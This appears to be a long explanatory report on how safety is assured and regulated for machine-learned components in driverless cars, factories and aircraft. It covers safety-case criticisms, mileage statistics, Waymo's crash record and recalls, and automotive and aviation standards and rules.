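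The number of situations also grows quickly. Ten conditions with three possible values each produce 59,049 situations, or about six for every photograph in this test, so most would have no data. Herd and colleagues suggest grouping related situations to reduce this problem. They have applied the method only to single components and leave combining several to future work.

### Confirmation bias and the case for safety cases

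Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known critic of safety cases. She argues that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could cause harm. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among the published criticisms of safety cases. Another criticism is that the value of a safety case depends on the regulatory culture, since a weak one may pass unless a reviewer has the time, knowledge and authority to reject it.

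SMIRK shows how a team can narrow its own test without meaning to. One of its requirements is that the data include every type of pedestrian in the operational domain. But the team took its list of types from the simulator's catalogue, so images of all eight figures in the catalogue were bound to meet the requirement. A critic who started from the hazard would have asked who walks along rural roads.

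Defenders can reply that every approval rests on an argument, whether or not anybody writes it down. An unwritten argument can contain the same bias, and outsiders cannot find it. Readers can criticise SMIRK's choice of pedestrians because Borg and colleagues published their reasoning.

Defenders also see defeaters as a direct answer to Leveson, because defeaters make the search for faults part of the work. A company could give this task to a separate team, and Yu and colleagues cite several attempts to have language models suggest defeaters. But a team under pressure can choose defeaters it knows how to answer. Chen and colleagues, who build on Assurance 2.0, still list confirmation bias as one of its unsolved problems.

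The evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is weak. A direct test would compare similar systems developed with and without them, but industries that introduce safety cases usually change other practices at the same time. Research on learned components adds little evidence. *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers who propose assurance methods often don't show in case studies that real networks satisfy the claims. Defenders could fairly answer that the standards for conventional software have a similar weakness, since they rest on the principle that stricter rules leave fewer mistakes.

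The effort of producing a safety case is harder to justify without clear evidence of benefit. Sivakumar and colleagues mention a 200-page preliminary safety case for monitoring traffic on airport surfaces. Engineers write most safety cases by hand and have to revise them when the system changes. If a detector's makers retrain it every few months, engineers might have to repeat much of this work each time, unless software can identify which claims a change affects.

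Confidence in the complete argument is also hard to quantify. If a safety case needs 50 claims to be true and engineers have 99% confidence in each, the union bound guarantees only 50% confidence in all of them. Even if the doubts were independent, the figure would be about 61%. Engineers might think both numbers are too low, but they would struggle to check. A weather forecaster can count how often it rains on days with a 90% forecast of rain, but safety engineers have few comparable systems to count, and a false claim may go unnoticed for years because accidents are rare.

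Supporters of Assurance 2.0 can avoid relying on a single number by asking whether any credible doubt, or "defeater", remains. Assessors may still disagree about which doubts are credible, and the evidence they need to settle this may be available only after the system has been in use for some time.

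## The view that the operating record should decide

Supporters of the fifth view think that later evidence should decide the matter. They argue that harm comes from the whole system, including the detector, the brakes, the road and the other drivers. A count of collisions over enough miles reflects all of these in their real proportions, along with repeated misses, information lost between components and hazards that nobody thought to list. It requires no definition of a pedestrian and no interface between detector and controller, so it works as well for an end-to-end network as for a modular car. It can also refute the other kinds of evidence. If engineers argue that a car will hit somebody at most once in ten million miles, and it hits five people in the first million, some part of their argument was wrong.

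The main difficulty is how many miles are enough.

### How long a record has to be

Suppose failures happen at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of no failures in n hours is then e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is −ln 0.05, or about 3. An engineer who has seen no failures in n hours therefore has a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n. A single failure in that time raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

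For the aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours, n is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that backup versions of the software don't solve the problem, because engineers would have to show that the versions fail independently, which would take a similar amount of testing.

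*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which update a prior belief with each observation. Someone who has watched a system run for t hours without failure, and knows nothing else about it, should give it only an even chance of running for another t hours without failure. By that reasoning, a thousand hours without failure justify very little confidence that the system will run for the next million without one.

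Driverless cars have an easier target if the aim is only to match human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires nearly a hundred recorded deaths.

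Collecting the record also exposes people to the risk it measures. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, they would kill about three people in 275 million miles.

### Waymo's record

Most companies with driverless cars publish little or no mileage, so comparisons with human drivers mainly concern Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In the peer-reviewed company study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with state records of human mileage and police-reported crashes. They divided crashes into eleven types and looked separately at more severe outcomes, such as serious injuries and airbag deployments. The largest reduction relative to human drivers was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

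Such comparisons are hard because US operators had to report almost any contact to the regulator, however slight, while human drivers fail to report many crashes to the police. Kusano and colleagues added an estimate of the unreported human crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint supported by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, instead read the operators' reports and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each incident if the car had carried no expensive sensors. They judged that 22% of 736 incidents were possibly reportable.

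Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The table compares the cars with human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

| Crashes | Waymo, number | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
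| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind by another vehicle | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | Not meaningful |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city gives a reduction of 67%, so the different mix of cities doesn't explain the result. The severity of another seven Waymo crashes is unknown. Even if all seven injured somebody, Waymo's injury rate would be about 72% below the human rate in the table.

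The evidence about deaths is much weaker. At the human rate, 50 million miles would have produced 1.1 fatal crashes on average, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate of 2.2 in these areas. The figures for pedestrians and cyclists are also too uncertain to show a difference.

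Longer records are becoming available. According to Quartz (2026), Waymo's newer figures cover more than 220 million miles up to March 2026 and put its rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries 94% below the human rate. But even if there were no fatal crashes in those miles, the record would show only that the rate of fatal crashes was at least 38% below 2.2 per 100 million miles.

#### What the comparison leaves open

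Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the study by Teoh and colleagues happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. This suggests its cars spent more of their time on slow streets, but mileage by speed limit, which could confirm this, was not available. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car could beat it and still drive worse than a careful person.

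Many driverless cars are empty when they crash, so there are fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers driverless crashes from all operators that report to the regulator. Somebody was hurt in 28% of them, compared with 66% of crashes of human-driven cars. Among driverless cars with people on board, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

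Operators also write the crash descriptions themselves. Jang used a language model to classify these descriptions and checked the results against other fields in the reports. According to those fields, the automated car had hit the other party in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang attributes the discrepancy to how operators frame events.

Insurance claims avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a Waymo study of 25.3 million miles, in which its cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with recent cars that have driver assistance. The methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is fairly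 strong evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less often in the places where they drove.

### Driving past school buses

In October 2025, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus. Drivers have to wait while a bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm. NHTSA noted that the company's system had by then driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about 2 million a week.

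Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. Afterwards, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the car drove on. The feature had not caused this behaviour before that release.

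Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault over about seven weeks, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles. It reported no collisions, so an assessor who counted only crashes would have seen nothing wrong. The company installed new software on all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November and announced a recall in December.

The August release may not be the whole explanation. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, and that violations in Austin continued after the recall. One of these, on 12 January 2026, had a different immediate cause. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the car stopped and sent a remote assistant a question about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the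 car drove past.

In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was fully installed. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

Supporters of operating records can point out that monitoring on real roads did find the fault, and that people pass school buses too. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. But a record reveals faults only in events that somebody counts. To compare Waymo with human drivers here, an assessor would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, which crash and mileage figures don't provide.

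### New software, cities and vehicles

The 100 million miles that Waymo had driven by July 2025 were evidence about earlier software. If an assessor refuses to count them for a new release, that release starts with no miles. At 2 million miles a week, it would take more than two and a half years to reach RAND's 275 million. The software with the school-bus fault was current for 11 weeks. Even if it had run on the whole fleet throughout, it would have covered only about 22 million miles. With no deaths in those miles, the upper bound on its fatality rate would be about 14 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 12 times RAND's figure for human drivers.

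However, if the assessor counts all the old miles, she assumes that no update made the car more dangerous. Neither choice is satisfactory, because most updates probably change the risk only slightly, but an occasional one may change it a lot.

A new place can cause similar problems. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% above the human rate, though that figure is based on just two crashes. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to future locations or other companies.

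Waymo did not operate driverless cars on freeways during that study. In 2026, the company recalled software that could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. NHTSA notes that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy. Data from city streets could not have shown how often a car would enter such a zone and continue at speed.

A fault can also go undetected through a long operating record if the conditions that trigger it are rare. Another 2026 recall concerns cars that might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA says the recall covers the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system, with dates going back to March 2022. Much of the mileage behind Waymo's good crash figures therefore came from software covered by the recall.

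A good overall record may also provide little evidence about rare conditions, as with fog in the tests by Herd and colleagues. Suppose a fleet has driven 50 million miles, 1% of them in heavy rain, and had no crashes in the rain. By the 3/n rule, its crash rate in heavy rain could still be as high as 6 per million miles. If the company expands to a city where 20% of driving is in heavy rain, the rain alone could add 1.2 crashes per million miles, which is almost as high as Waymo's whole measured rate.

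An old operating record may also not apply to a new vehicle, which could brake differently or have its cameras at a different height. Engineers can reuse the record only if they can show that these differences don't affect safety.

### How developers try to manage with fewer miles

#### Staged release

Developers can install new software on a few cars first and extend it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. Waymo distributed its school-bus fix this way over 12 days. This works only if serious faults appear during the early stages. If 5% of a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week tries a release for one week, it covers 100,000 miles. That gives a 95% chance of seeing any fault that occurs at least once in 33,000 miles. School-bus citations occurred once per 1.2 million miles, so the same trial would have had only about an 8% chance of producing one, and no chance during the school holidays.

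Before release, engineers can also run a new component in shadow mode, where it processes live sensor data but its output has no effect on the car, so its mistakes endanger nobody. But this is still an offline test, so engineers have to assume that the component would perform as well in the closed loop.

#### Simulated replay

Engineers can rerun recorded drives in a simulator with the new software. They have to either assume that other road users would have behaved as recorded or model how they would have reacted. They also have to include everything that influenced the outcome. A replay of the January bus incident with only the driving software would omit the remote assistant's wrong answer.

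Companies use similar calculations to compare a car with a human driver. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Blad quotes Waymo's account that the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and that an attentive human driver, as modeled by the company, would have hit the child at about 14. The result depends on the model's reaction time and on where the comparison starts. If the simulated driver also approaches at 17 miles an hour, the calculation leaves out whether a careful person would already have slowed down because children and a crossing guard were nearby.

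Simulation can also generate new traffic instead of replaying old drives. *TeraSim* (2025) ran about 6,000 tests of the planning module in Autoware, an open-source driving system, and estimated one crash every 240 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. The planner received perfect information about its surroundings, so the estimate leaves out detector errors. To apply the estimate to a real road, engineers would also have to assume that the simulated traffic is realistic. The high crash rate may partly reflect unrealistic traffic or a poor match between the planner and the simulator.

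#### Near misses and minor crashes

An engineer can estimate the number of fatal crashes sooner by counting more frequent events, such as hard braking, close passes or minor crashes. This assumes that the ratio of these events to fatal crashes is known and stays the same.

In the data from Teoh and colleagues, human drivers had about 184 police-reported crashes for each fatal one. If the same ratio applied to Waymo, its 64 crashes would imply about 0.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a third of the human rate. But the ratio may not apply, because Waymo has a different mix of crashes. For example, it rarely hits other vehicles from behind. The ratio could also change with the software. A release that brakes earlier for ordinary hazards but fails to brake for one rare, deadly hazard would have fewer near misses and more deaths.

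#### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers can also combine the miles with what they knew before the car went into service. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), by Zhao, Salako and colleagues, applies a cautious version of this idea, conservative Bayesian inference, to driverless cars. In a simple case, the engineers state only that they have confidence θ that the rate of fatal crashes is at most ε. They want to show that it is no higher than a less demanding limit, p. The method then looks for the least favourable belief consistent with their statement, which is that the rate is either exactly ε or just above p. After n miles without a fatal crash, their confidence that the rate is at most p is at least

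θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Suppose p is the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and ε is a tenth of that. If θ is 90%, the engineers reach 95% confidence after 76 million miles instead of 275 million. If θ is only 50%, they need 300 million, so their earlier evidence doesn't reduce the mileage needed. A fatal crash at the end of the 76 million miles would reduce their confidence from 95% to 66% or less.

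The saving therefore depends on whether 90% was a reasonable starting figure. Engineers have to base it on proofs, tests and expert judgement, and they have few ways to check it. For a new software version, they also have to judge how likely it is that the update did no harm. If they are 95% confident that the old version met the limit ε and 95% confident that the update did not raise the rate, the union bound gives a θ of 90%. A second update with the same doubt would reduce θ to 85% unless they had gathered enough new miles in between.

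## How standards and regulators divide the problem

Standards and regulations determine much of the evidence a manufacturer has to produce, so it cannot simply choose whichever of the five views it finds most convincing. Cars, factories and aircraft have separate rules. Within one industry, engineers may use one standard for hardware faults and another for a network that works as designed but fails to detect a person. Regulators also act at different times. Aviation authorities examine equipment before anyone flies with it, while the US road-safety regulator mostly acts after something has gone wrong.

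### One missed pedestrian under four car standards

The main safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262 (2011), covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. These ratings determine an assurance level from A to D, where D is the strictest, the reverse of aviation's order. At level D, random hardware faults may defeat a safety function no more than about once in 100 million hours. This limit does not count a working network's failures to recognise people, because the standard does not class them as malfunctions. A computer that meets the limit could therefore run a network that misses 7% of pedestrians, as SMIRK's requirements allow.

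ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, because the specification is incomplete, the function performs too poorly in some conditions, or people misuse the system in ways the maker could have foreseen. The search for unknown hazardous scenarios that Borg and colleagues describe comes from this standard.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for AI in road vehicles, including how to set requirements for training data, analyse a model's errors and monitor the model in service. Engineers use it together with the two older standards. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

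UL 4600 (2020) covers the safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Developers must address each topic on its long lists or explain why it doesn't apply. The standard sets no maximum accident rate. A braking system that assists a driver falls outside its intended scope, so this comparison assumes that the car is driverless and hits a woman in a dark coat at dusk because its detector missed her.

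| Standard | Possible cause | What the developers should have done |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A memory fault changed some of the network's weights | Detect the fault and bring the car to a safe stop |
| ISO 21448 | Everything worked, but the detector performs poorly on dark clothing at dusk | Search for such conditions, then improve the detector or exclude them from the operational domain |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The training data showed few people at dusk, or the labellers overlooked them | Set requirements for the data and check the data against them |
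| UL 4600 | The safety case relied on daytime tests for a claim about dusk | Challenge the claim, and revise it when near misses in service contradict it |

The last three rows could all describe the same failure to detect the woman. The team that finds the weakness at dusk may have no control over the training data, and the people who write the safety case may never see either team's results. The first row describes a different cause, but a corrupted weight and a badly trained one can both produce an image with no box around the woman. Unless the car records enough about the network's internal state, investigators may not be able to tell which standard's methods failed.

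If somebody had blinded the camera on purpose, a fifth standard, for cybersecurity, would apply.

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are both meant to remove unreasonable risk, but neither provides a formula for adding the risk from malfunctions to the risk from poor performance. A manufacturer that wants at most one collision in ten million miles has to decide for itself how to divide that allowance among the possible causes.

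The law also differs between the US and Europe. US manufacturers certify their own cars, and the rule on pedestrian braking requires the cars to pass track tests, however the manufacturer built the detector. If the cars prove unsafe, the regulator can investigate and seek a recall, as it did with Waymo. In Europe, an authority has to approve each type of car before the manufacturer can sell it.

### Industrial control

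Factories and chemical plants mostly use IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, from which ISO 26262 developed. It has four safety integrity levels. For a system in continuous use, the lowest allows up to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and the highest up to one in 100 million. At every level except the lowest, the 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults.

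In 2024 the international bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess the first with existing safety standards. The second needs additional methods, which engineers can identify, but they know of no sufficient methods for the third. The report also distinguishes AI that makes safety decisions from AI used only during development.

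A robot arm might use a camera and a neural network to stop whenever a worker comes near. If the network is the only protection, it makes the safety decision, and engineers have to show that available methods are sufficient to assure it. If a conventional light curtain also stops the arm, and the network only slows the arm earlier to avoid unnecessary stops, engineers can base most of the safety argument on the light curtain. A technical report gives advice but doesn't set requirements, so ISO and IEC are developing a further document, TS 22440, to set them.

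### Learning assurance in European aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published the most detailed guidance on learned components in aircraft. Its central idea is learning assurance, which EASA's March 2024 concept paper (Issue 02) defines as the planned and systematic work of showing that engineers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must then meet its requirements, perform well on data it has not seen and tolerate disturbances.

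The W-shaped process puts this into practice. For a network that finds the runway in camera images, engineers would

1. state the runways, distances, light and weather in which the network has to work;
2. collect and label images that represent those conditions, and keep the final test images separate;
3. train the network on the ground and test it on images it has not seen;
4. convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse;
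5. test it with the camera, the displays and the rest of the system.

The fourth step matters because developers train networks on powerful computers but may have to use coarser arithmetic on the aircraft. A runway that scores just above the detection threshold in the laboratory could then fall just below it in flight. The third step includes an objective that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe as quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse the network could be on new data than in the tests. A simple bound applies to n independent test images on which the network's error rate was e. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate is no higher than

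e + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For 10,000 test images, an error rate of 2% and δ = 5%, the bound is about 3.2%. Like a conformal set, the bound is valid only if the images in service come from the same source as the test images.

Engineers also have to make the network's results understandable to people with different needs. An accident investigator may need a detailed account of how the network reached an answer, whereas a pilot about to land needs a short one in time to act.

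EASA acknowledges that current technology may not be able to meet some of the agency's objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods developers should use to meet them. A team could therefore choose a weak bound or an unrepresentative test and learn only late in the project that EASA won't accept it.

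#### Which functions EASA will consider

EASA's 2024 paper limits learned components to less critical functions. The table combines these limits with the usual failure rates for large aircraft and the 3/n rule for failure-free hours.

| Assurance level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate | Failure-free hours needed to show it | Supervised learning | Unsupervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
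| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | Accepted | Not accepted |
| D | Minor | No calculation required | – | Accepted | Accepted |

Supervised learning uses training examples that come with the correct answer, such as labelled images, while unsupervised learning uses examples without answers. EASA set the limits because experience is lacking and there are no agreed methods for some objectives at the highest levels.

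The limit is also roughly the point beyond which operating experience is no longer a practical check. A hundred aircraft that each fly ten hours a day would collect 300,000 hours in ten months, but they would need 82 years to collect the hours required for level B.

EASA also forbids developers to lower the assurance level of individual parts inside an AI/ML constituent, its term for the learned model together with the software that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs. The wording seems to allow a monitor outside the constituent, as in ASTM's F3269 standard. If a trusted monitor could prevent the catastrophic outcome, developers might argue that the whole constituent should have a lower assurance level.

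#### From guidance to binding rules

The concept papers are not binding. On 10 November 2025, EASA began to turn them into rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, based on the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The specifications are general, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to the regulations for each area of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments on the first proposal had closed in March, and that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

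Meanwhile, the guidance has moved on to harder cases. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicitly stated knowledge. It also covers more autonomous systems. EASA groups applications by how much authority people give them:

- At Level 1, the system assists a person, who makes the decisions.
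- At Level 2, it can select and carry out actions, but a person oversees it and can override it.
- At Level 3, it has full authority, and a person either supervises from a distance or is not involved.

The W-shaped process is harder to apply to reinforcement learning because there is no fixed set of labelled examples to check. The controller generates its own data by acting in a simulator, so engineers also have to justify the simulator and the reward.

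*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post about the paper's opening chapters, reports another proposed change, which would let EASA reduce an AI function's required assurance level by one if the function makes flying safer overall. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. Until now, developers have received no such credit for accidents that a system prevents. It would be difficult to demonstrate the benefit before the system has an operating record. According to the post, the proposal lets developers gather data in "shadow operations", which resemble shadow mode in cars.

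### The FAA and a cruise-level adviser

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules, whereas EASA wants general guidance first and approvals afterwards. When a project raises a question that existing rules don't cover, the FAA and the applicant settle it in an issue paper, a document that records how the applicant may show compliance.

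Collins Aerospace used this route for a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The usual algorithm takes a lot of computing, so Collins replaced it with a small neural network. It chose the function deliberately as a low-risk trial. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the function has assurance level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe what the company gave the FAA:

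- the network's design, its purpose and the conditions in which it would operate;
- the training data, how Collins collected them and how it trained the network;
- test results for accuracy and reliability.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper, which applies to several of the FAA's minimum standards for equipment. The agreement settles what evidence Collins has to provide, but does not by itself show that the FAA has approved a product containing the network.

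The case is also easier than most. Because the network replaces an existing algorithm, engineers can presumably run that algorithm to find the right answer for any test, as researchers did with the tables for ACAS X. A detector for runways or other aircraft has no such reference. A poor recommendation from the network would probably waste fuel, and the pilot can ignore it. The agreement is a useful precedent for the form of the evidence, but it does little to show how much a level A function would need.

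The FAA has told companies that it expects them to measure certain properties of a trained model, including how closely its outputs match the expected ones, its expected error and the statistical confidence in that figure, how much its outputs change when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. For the cruise adviser, engineers might check whether a slight change in the wind forecast changes the recommended altitude by thousands of feet. They would then write a requirement for each property and show that the deployed system meets it.

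A developer who wants to sell in both markets may have to prepare both kinds of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicated certification could make learned functions too expensive to use. They recommend joint pilot projects and a common standard.

### The joint standard

That common standard has been in preparation since 2019. SAE International, an engineering standards body based in the United States, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, formed a joint committee to write it. EUROCAE calls the document ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. It would fit between the existing standards for whole aircraft systems and those for software and hardware, which would stay as they are.

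The committee limited the first edition of the standard to supervised learning, to models that stay fixed in service and to functions no more critical than level C, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). It has no agreed guidance for levels A and B. The standard's limit for aircraft matches EASA's, but its limit for ground systems does not. Air traffic software has its own four assurance levels, with level 1 the strictest. EASA's 2024 paper excludes levels 1 and 2, while the draft standard excludes only level 1. Unless one of them changes, a developer could follow the standard for a level 2 function that EASA would not consider.

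The schedule has slipped. The first SAE ballot in 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026. Reports on human factors and information security, which the standard does not cover, have the same target date. The worked examples are due in June 2027, along with an analysis of what the standard would need to cover reinforcement learning. Developers who use reinforcement learning will therefore have EASA's guidance well before the industry has a standard for following it.

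EASA worries that ED-324 will arrive too late to support its rules. The FAA's more basic objection is that the draft concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) does describe the draft as a "process standard". The committee replies in its slides that its approach is performance-based, with thresholds and acceptable errors.

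### Approvals so far

Forecasts of the first approval have repeatedly been too early. In 2024, the Swiss start-up Daedalean expected certification by early 2025 for PilotEye, a camera system that uses a neural network to detect objects (Warwick, 2024, *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*). In October 2024, the head of EASA's AI programme said the agency's framework would allow certification of a Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). In September 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues still expected the first formal approvals by the end of the year.

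There is still no clear public record that EASA or the FAA has approved a learned function for a certified aircraft. One likely candidate for the first was a system that warns pilots when the aircraft may run off the end of the runway, which EASA approved for Embraer's E-Jet E2 airliners in July 2026. But Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) describes algorithms that use speed, weight, flap setting, braking and runway condition, and does not mention machine learning, so it would be wrong to count this system as the first.

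### Changes after approval

The FAA and EASA both want the model to stay fixed once it is in service. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which engineers train before deployment, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt, and plans to start with learned AI. Engineers can still retrain a network on the ground, but the result is a new version that needs its own evidence. Under EASA's guidance, an approval does not automatically carry over when the network moves to a different computer, and developers have to work out which objectives the change affects.

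Aviation rules slow down both harmful and useful updates. Under those rules, Waymo's school-bus fault and its repair might both have taken longer to reach the road.

The EU AI Act is more permissive. It requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, but if the system continues to learn, changes that the manufacturer planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. To use this exemption, a manufacturer would have to predict the effect of learning well enough to describe it in advance, which is difficult for a network that learns from whatever its camera records.

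### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies across industries. An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a safety component in certain regulated products or is intended for one of a list of sensitive uses. Makers of high-risk systems have to manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, give users clear instructions and provide for human oversight. They also have to achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act does not set a maximum failure rate.

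The Act covers cars and aircraft only indirectly. They remain under their own safety laws, but future rules made under those laws must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. Article 108 makes this link for aviation, and EASA's rulemaking plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, names it as one basis for the work. The manufacturer of the braking car would meet these requirements through vehicle approval rules.

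The duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, which include safety components in road-traffic management and electricity supply, and in August 2027 for regulated products. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The delay gives EASA and the standards committees more time to finish the detailed rules, but it does not directly change when an aircraft function needs approval.

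### Whether following the process shows a low failure rate

All these regimes rely at least partly on prescribing steps for developers, on the assumption that a developer who follows the right steps will produce a system that rarely fails. Critics doubt that following the steps is evidence of any particular failure rate.

Standards differ on whether an assurance level implies a failure rate. In DO-178C, the standard for conventional airborne software, a level determines how many objectives developers have to meet (26 at level D, 62 at C, 69 at B and 71 at A), and nobody converts these counts into failures per hour. IEC 61508 attaches a range of failure rates to each level, but for software it prescribes techniques and doesn't require developers to measure the rate. A developer can therefore use the techniques for the highest level without measuring whether the software fails less than once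 in 100 million hours.

Defenders of these rules can point to aviation, where airliners have flown for decades with software developed under them and coding mistakes have rarely caused crashes. They can also argue that an authority that rejected process evidence would have to reject nearly all critical software, because, as Butler and Finelli showed, nobody can test for a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

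The safety record is hard to interpret, though, because every airliner follows similar rules and there is no comparable fleet that doesn't. Experienced engineers, duplicated equipment and trained pilots may explain much of the safety. Software can also comply with the rules while its requirements contain a deadly mistake. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software did what its requirements stated, but those requirements allowed it to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly in response to one faulty sensor.

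The argument from experience is even weaker for learned components, because stricter rules cannot remove all of a network's errors. Some of the rules also become less effective when applied to neural networks. At level C, tests have to run every statement in the code. At level B, they also have to cover every outcome of every decision, and at level A they have to show that each condition can change a decision by itself. A few images could satisfy all three requirements for a neural network. This may be one reason the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

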